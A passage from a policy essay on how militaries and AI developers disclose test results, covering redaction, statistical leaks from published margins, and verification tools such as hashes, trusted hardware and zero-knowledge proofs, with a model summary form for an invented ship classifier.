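A government that buys a foreign weapon can demand test data in the contract, but everyone else has to judge from what the testers publish. The table applies the four questions from the first section to nine accounts of testing.

| Case | Who tested what? | Problems admitted | Withheld | Who could check the withheld part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRASM missile, fiscal 2025 entry | The Navy, under a plan the testing office approved | Easy test conditions, unfinished checks on simulations | Results of the seven-missile firing, marked | Congress |
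| F-35, public entry of January 2022 | A joint team, with the testing office judging | Shortfalls, mostly as arrows and "no" | Fault counts, failure rates and causes, often unmarked | Congress, and anyone after the leak |
| F-35, released copy of the February 2024 report | The same | Canceled trials, too few modern opponents, poor upkeep | Most combat results and all verdicts, marked | Lawmakers and staff with clearances |
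| Missile defense, fiscal 2025 chapter | Mostly the agency that develops it | Weak simulations, few kinds of countermeasure | Chance of a hit, meaning of "simple" | Congress |
| X-62A dogfights | The developers' government partners | Unspecified differences from simulation | The score, the count of automatic interventions | No known outside body |
| Maven accuracy figures | An Army corps that helped develop it | Poor results, worst in snow | Number of images, software version | Congress, in principle |
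| Medical chatbots | Clinicians, under a nonprofit | More than 800 possible faults | Model names, severity, number of conversations | No known outside body |
| Nuclear-question filter | Anthropic, with NNSA checking labels | Missed prompts, false alarms in live use | Warning signs and prompts | NNSA |
| White House model reviews | Federal reviewers | None | The rules, the benchmarks and all results | A court, for the rules |

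The testing office admitted the most, and it is the only one of these testers that the law requires to publish every year. DARPA and Anthropic chose when to publish, and did so when they had a success to announce. The Pentagon volunteered its 800 findings about medical chatbots but did not name the models, so the admission embarrassed no one. But the F-35 entry of January 2022 shows that a duty to publish is not enough if the law sets no minimum content.

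The danger of helping an enemy does little to explain how much the Pentagon published about each test. It published less about the medical test, which was the safest to describe in full, than about an anti-ship missile.

The LRASM entry explains much of the test method but gives no results, while the Maven figures come with almost no explanation of method. The Maven figures are the worse trade-off, because an enemy can act on "30 percent in snow" but a citizen cannot tell whether that figure came from ten images or ten thousand.

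Commercial developers have no hit rates to protect, but their reports on AI tests are no better, so secrecy isn't the only reason such reports are thin. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of the cases it examined, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold about half the time. A military that published its settings and had a second party repeat the test would be ahead of common civilian practice, even if it kept the score secret.

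### When an admitted failure is evidence

An admitted failure is evidence of honest testing only if a careless or dishonest tester would have been less likely to report it. The testing office's totals for fiscal 2025 allow a rough calculation. DOT&E judged four of 11 systems effective, after passing 53 percent over the previous nine years. If a tester passes each system with probability *p*, and the verdicts are independent, then:

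probability of exactly 4 passes in 11 = 330 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷

The number 330 is the number of ways to choose four systems out of 11.

| Tester | Share of systems passed | Probability of 4 passes in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| As strict as the office has usually been | 53 percent | 0.13 |
| Lenient | 75 percent | 0.006 |
| Rubber stamp | 95 percent | 0.0000002 |

The result is about 600,000 times as likely from the usual office as from the rubber stamp, which would produce it with a probability of about 2 in 10 million. It is only about 20 times as likely from the usual office as from the lenient tester. The factor of 600,000 is too high because the verdicts are not independent. Several systems can fail in the same year for a shared reason, such as a new kind of cyberattack, which makes a bad year less surprising under any tester.

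Because the 53 percent comes from the office's own record, the calculation shows that the office was about as strict as usual, but not that its usual standard is right.

Readers also cannot tell from the summary whether the office invented the totals, because a deceiver would pick a believable number, perhaps by copying the usual pass rate. Suppose a foreign analyst starts out 50 percent sure that the office is honest, 40 percent sure that it is a rubber stamp and 10 percent sure that it makes up plausible figures. After reading "four of 11", the analyst should rule out the rubber stamp almost entirely but still consider honesty five times as likely as invention, at 83 percent to 17 percent.

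Pass rates can also mislead when an honest testing office has too few people. If a weapon has a fault that appears in one run out of ten, testers who make 20 runs have an 88 percent chance of seeing it, while testers who make only five have a 41 percent chance. The smaller team will therefore pass more faulty weapons. The auditors who reviewed the cuts to the testing office warned of this risk. A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

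### What makes a false summary expensive

Economists call a message a costly signal if sending it falsely would cost more than sending it honestly. A summary can work this way because the people who write it risk penalties if it is false.

A legal duty to report is the most obvious deterrent, since an official who signs a false report to Congress risks a career. The duty also sets a date for the annual report, so readers notice if it is missing. The office issues its oversight lists at irregular intervals, however, and POGO warned that it is hard to know whether one has found them all. But a law deters only if somebody enforces it, and POGO argues that the Pentagon appears to have broken federal law by removing the links to its old reports.

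Naming the system tested matters as much as the law. In its fiscal 2025 summary, DOT&E listed general limits on testing, including safety restrictions and "networks or sub-systems off-limits to cyber testing", without tying them to any system, so nobody can contradict the list. The entry on LRASM gives the month, the type of aircraft and the number of missiles, so the crews and range staff would know if it were false.

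Program managers have the data and the motive to object to an invented failure, and their service secretary can object in print. No program manager will complain about an invented success, so a published failure is harder to fake than a published success, regardless of how likely each is.

Leaks and later releases, such as the two F-35 reports that POGO published, also make false announcements riskier. Suppose a navy falsely announces a trial in which 18 operators flew with Gannet, the hypothetical ship classifier. If each operator has a 5 percent chance of publicly contradicting the story over the next few years, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one will.

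That figure assumes that the operators decide independently. A strict secrecy law or a few prosecutions could silence all 18 at once. The same statement is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a government with no free press, no independent auditors and no group like POGO, even if that government is telling the truth.

### What silence means

According to the "unraveling" argument in economics, withholding results should never work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument, which goes back to Paul Milgrom's work in 1981. Suppose five navies have tested ship classifiers, and everyone knows it. The navy with the best result publishes it. Observers then conclude that the other four did worse, so the second-best navy gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst is silent.

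The argument depends on three conditions: the audience must know that the sender has a result, publishing it must not harm the sender, and false results must be impossible to publish. Military testing usually fails all three. Outsiders do not know whether anyone independent has tested the current version of Maven. Publishing a hit rate helps an enemy, so a navy with an excellent classifier has a good reason to stay silent. A rival cannot verify a published number, so it could be false.

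The blog discusses a further reason for silence, which is uncertainty about the audience's preferences. A military summary has several audiences with opposite wishes. A high success rate for missile interceptors would reassure Japan and might push China to build more missiles, while a low one would do the reverse. A government that can't predict which reaction will matter more may publish nothing, whatever the result.

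How readers interpret silence also depends on what news they expect. DARPA had publicized an earlier win, so its silence about the 2023 dogfights looked like bad news. The testing office has a duty to report problems, so readers take an entry that lists none as good news, which is why the unmarked cuts of January 2022 were so misleading.

Leaks may make official silence harder to interpret. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models a manager who must decide whether to disclose information before seeing what the press will report, which may be true or false. It finds no stable outcome in which managers follow a fixed rule about when to speak. If officials behave similarly, two governments with the same test result could make different choices, and an observer could not infer the result from silence. Anonymous accounts of the Minab strike put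 the Pentagon in roughly the manager's position.

### Figures that leak

Testers often publish a margin of error in place of a result, and readers can sometimes turn it back into the result. For *n* independent trials with a success rate *p*, the usual 95 percent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a navy withholds its classifier's success rate but publishes that it ran 100 trials with a margin of 7.8 percentage points. A reader can rearrange the formula:

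p × (1 − p) = 100 × (0.078 ÷ 1.96)² ≈ 0.16

In 100 trials, only a success rate of 20 or 80 percent gives a margin that rounds to 7.8. Nobody fields a classifier that is right 20 percent of the time, so the reader can work out that the secret rate is 80 percent.

The navy can avoid this by publishing the worst-case margin. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50 percent, which gives a margin of 9.8 points for 100 trials. Anyone could calculate that figure from the number of trials, so publishing it reveals the test's precision but not its result.

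Stating that a system "met the requirement" reveals a minimum score if the requirement is public. If a published contract requires 80 percent, a rival learns that the classifier scored at least that. Adding a confidence level raises the minimum. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 80 percent, a tester with 100 trials needs at least 87 successes.

A sentence without numbers can also leak information if the missing number is public elsewhere. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on Iran, and the testing office wrote that the bombs "functioned as intended". If that covers every bomb dropped, all 14 worked. With an 80 percent success rate, the chance of 14 successes in a row would be less than 5 percent, so a reader can be fairly confident that the true success rate is higher.

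Separate publications can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Suppose a navy announces that its classifier worked on 31 of 40 flights, and an auditor later writes that it worked on 27 of the 30 daytime flights. Readers can then work out that it worked on only 4 of the 10 night flights. Similarly, if the published plan is to stop testing after the twentieth success, reporting that the test took 25 trials reveals a success rate of 80 percent.

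Small test counts are much safer to publish than they look. FlightGlobal, citing the fiscal 2025 report, wrote that only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a Navy missile for attacking radars, succeeded against simulated air defenses. One success in three is consistent with a true success rate between about 1 and 91 percent. The office therefore disclosed an embarrassing result for a named weapon but revealed very little about its success rate. A description of what went wrong in the other two tests would be more sensitive.

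### Making withheld text checkable

Marking every redaction is the easiest improvement. The markers should all be the same size so that readers can't guess the length of a hidden number from the width of its marker.

A trusted outsider who reads both the full and redacted versions can tell the public whether the cuts were fair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done this for Anthropic. METR (2025) compared the two drafts of a risk report and found the cuts "justified on balance". In a review of a later risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR also drew on evidence from its previous review of an Anthropic report, for which it had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated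 R&D" section* (2026). METR's willingness to disagree makes its approval of the 2025 cuts more believable. GAO's auditors could do this for the Pentagon domestically, but no such reader exists between rival states.

Governments can also use a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. If the testing office printed the hash of each classified report in the public version, a committee with the classified copy could calculate the hash and announce whether it matched. If the Pentagon later released an altered report, anyone could detect the change by calculating its hash.

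*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes such a scheme for a country that won't hand over a list of its nuclear sites all at once, with North Korea as the example. The scheme divides the country's map into 151,200 points and records what is at each one, including "nothing". A computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. North Korea would publish only that string. It could later reveal one site, with the few hashes that connect it to the published string, and inspectors would know that the entry was in the original list.

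This design would suit a test report. If the office split a report into 1,024 passages, it could release any one of them with ten hashes and keep the other 1,023 secret.

A passage that contains only a hit rate in whole percentages has 101 possible versions, so a rival could hash all of them and see which one matches. Philippe and colleagues add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible. They also include a random number from the other side, to prove that nobody prepared the declaration before receiving that number. They suggest combining several hash functions, because any one of them can weaken with age. Each government could then insist on including one that it trusts.

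A hash proves that a text is unchanged, but a government could write a false report and hash that. It would still have to settle on the lie before knowing what auditors, leaks or a war might reveal. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check whether the declaration is true, but nobody can inspect a missile test after the missile has hit the sea. Checking a report of one would have to depend on logs, recordings and witnesses.

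The hash is also of little use if nobody ever opens the report, so the report needs a release date. A missile may stay in service for 30 years, but developers replace AI models much faster, so a navy could publish most of a report a few years after retiring the version it describes. The main objection is that a new version often shares training data with the old one and may share its weaknesses. The results by weather and vessel type might therefore have to stay secret for longer than the rest.

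Tools for civilian AI tests are only starting to include such features. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, a 2026 proposal for a common test format, still produces unsigned files that anyone handling them can edit. Its developers plan to add hashes, signatures and a sealed mode that hides the expected answers from the team building the AI system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public log to which users can only add entries, so that outsiders would notice a deletion. Such a log would stop a testing office from quietly replacing an inconvenient hash.

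### Proving that a test took place

A published hash can also identify the AI model itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method for auditing companies that sell access to language models. A company publishes the hash of its model, and auditors can then check whether customers get that model. A navy could likewise publish the hash of the version it tested, and inspectors could compare it with the software on the aircraft. This would help with systems that developers update every few months.

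Showing that a particular test was run on the model is harder. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester the encrypted test. The chip runs the test on the model and signs a statement with a key that never leaves the chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each side would learn only the final result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that hiding the test keeps developers from training a model to pass it.

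In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests, with 500 prompts each, on a small language model. The signed result includes hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. Secrecy was expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without sealing and 12 cents on a graphics chip. The sealed environment was also about 100 times slower than the graphics chip. The researchers expect newer chips to cut the extra cost to about five times.

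The model also had to be compressed to fit, and the compressed version answered 51.4 percent of the questions on one test correctly, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version. A navy would have to make sure that the model in the sealed test was the same version as the one on its aircraft.

The main weakness between rivals is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and China is unlikely to trust a signature from an Amazon machine in Virginia. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of them could then expose the model and the test. A government also owns the building where the machine sits, and researchers have broken into such environments by tampering with a computer's memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes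 the difficulty of defeating these methods on today's hardware as uncertain.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a stated result. Anyone can check it without repeating the computation, seeing the secret inputs or relying on a trusted chip. A developer would publish a hash of the model and then prove that the model matching that hash got a certain score.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers eight years of such work and names the heavy computation needed to produce proofs as one of the main obstacles. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rates the method as still needing research, and none of the four vendors in its survey sells it. The method has been demonstrated on small models, but for the largest models the extra computing is far beyond what is commercially practical. Programs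 that label ships in photographs are usually much smaller than the leading language models, so they may be a more realistic first use.

The existing designs, however, prove the wrong thing for a military. The scheme in *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) keeps the model secret but makes the test material and the score public, and a navy would want to hide both. It could instead prove that the model completed a test whose hash it had published, or that the score passed a threshold. The threshold would also have to stay secret, because otherwise the proof would reveal a minimum for the score.

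Even a perfect proof covers only what happens inside a computer. It would show that Gannet had processed 9,000 images, but not that the images resembled a real sea, that the crews existed or that anyone flew. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes making an evaluation secure as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, and making it effective as "a complex and long-term scientific endeavor."

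*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for methods of checking compliance that would work against states determined to cheat, but it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A ship classifier would be far too small to fall within its scope.

A state could offer evidence about its own testing without waiting for an agreement. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) examines how states might confirm that they are keeping commitments made outside any treaty. UNIDIR, which published the study, gives moratoriums on nuclear test explosions as an example. A promise to test military AI carefully is a similar commitment, though much vaguer.

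### A model summary for a classifier

The invented Gannet entry in the section on the 2024 manual was a paragraph, which can leave things out without anyone noticing. A form with fixed lines is harder to abuse. The form below uses the same invented facts, adds a few more, and draws on the records that the Pentagon's manual requires.

| Line | Entry for Gannet 3.2 | Why it has this form |
|---|---|---|
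| Version | 3.2, with the model's hash | Inspectors can check that aircraft carry the tested model |
| Testers | The navy's independent test agency; outside observers on 9 of 24 flights | Observers are extra witnesses |
| Keeper of the test data | A trusted agent who answers to the test agency | The manual leaves this open |
| Training data | 210,000 images; sources withheld | An enemy could tamper with a named source |
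| Independent test data | 9,000 images of 600 vessels, none used in training; 15 percent synthetic | Developers never saw them |
| Margin of error | At most 4.0 points, worst case, counted by vessel | Reveals only the number of vessels |
| Conditions | Seven of nine tested; names withheld | Shows a gap without locating it |
| Users | 18 ordinary operators; findings withheld | Their habits could help an enemy |
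| Attacks | Evasion and copying tried, results withheld; poisoning not tested because training records were incomplete | Separates a secret result from a missing one |
| Unexpected behavior | 41 cases, 29 corrected; two of the other 12 in the most serious category | Totals give an enemy little to copy |
| Scores | Accuracy, precision and recall withheld | They are the performance figures |
| Verdict on the testing | Partly adequate, by published criteria | Readers can see the standard |
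| Verdict on the system | Withheld | Tells Congress that a verdict exists |
| Later changes | None; a new version needs a new summary | Stops an old result from covering new software |
| Program manager's reply | In full, or "none received" | Gives the person with most to lose a chance to object |
| Full report | Hash; delivered to the defense committees; release five years after version 3.2 retires | Fixes the text and sets a date |

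The testers must fill in every line, and may answer only with a fact, "withheld", "not tested" or "none". This prevents the confusion, seen in the LRASM entry, between a secret result and a verdict nobody has reached. If the navy publishes the blank form before the trial, it also can't drop a line whose answer turned out badly.

The margin of error is based on the number of vessels because 15 photographs of one ship are not 15 separate trials. Using all 9,000 images would give a worst-case margin of 1.0 point and make the test look four times as precise as it was.

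The hardest decision is whether to publish the verdict on the system. The American testing office usually publishes such verdicts, and even "effective in some conditions" would be very useful to the legislature. But when the system is a single classifier with a known job, an enemy who read "not effective" could stop worrying about patrol aircraft. Publishing the verdict on the testing and withholding the one on the system is a reasonable compromise, as long as the committees have both.

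Summaries of later versions need care, because a rival will compare them with earlier ones. If next year's conditions line read "nine of nine, now including snow", readers would learn that version 3.2, which some aircraft might still be using, had never been tested in snow. The navy should update the number without naming the new condition.
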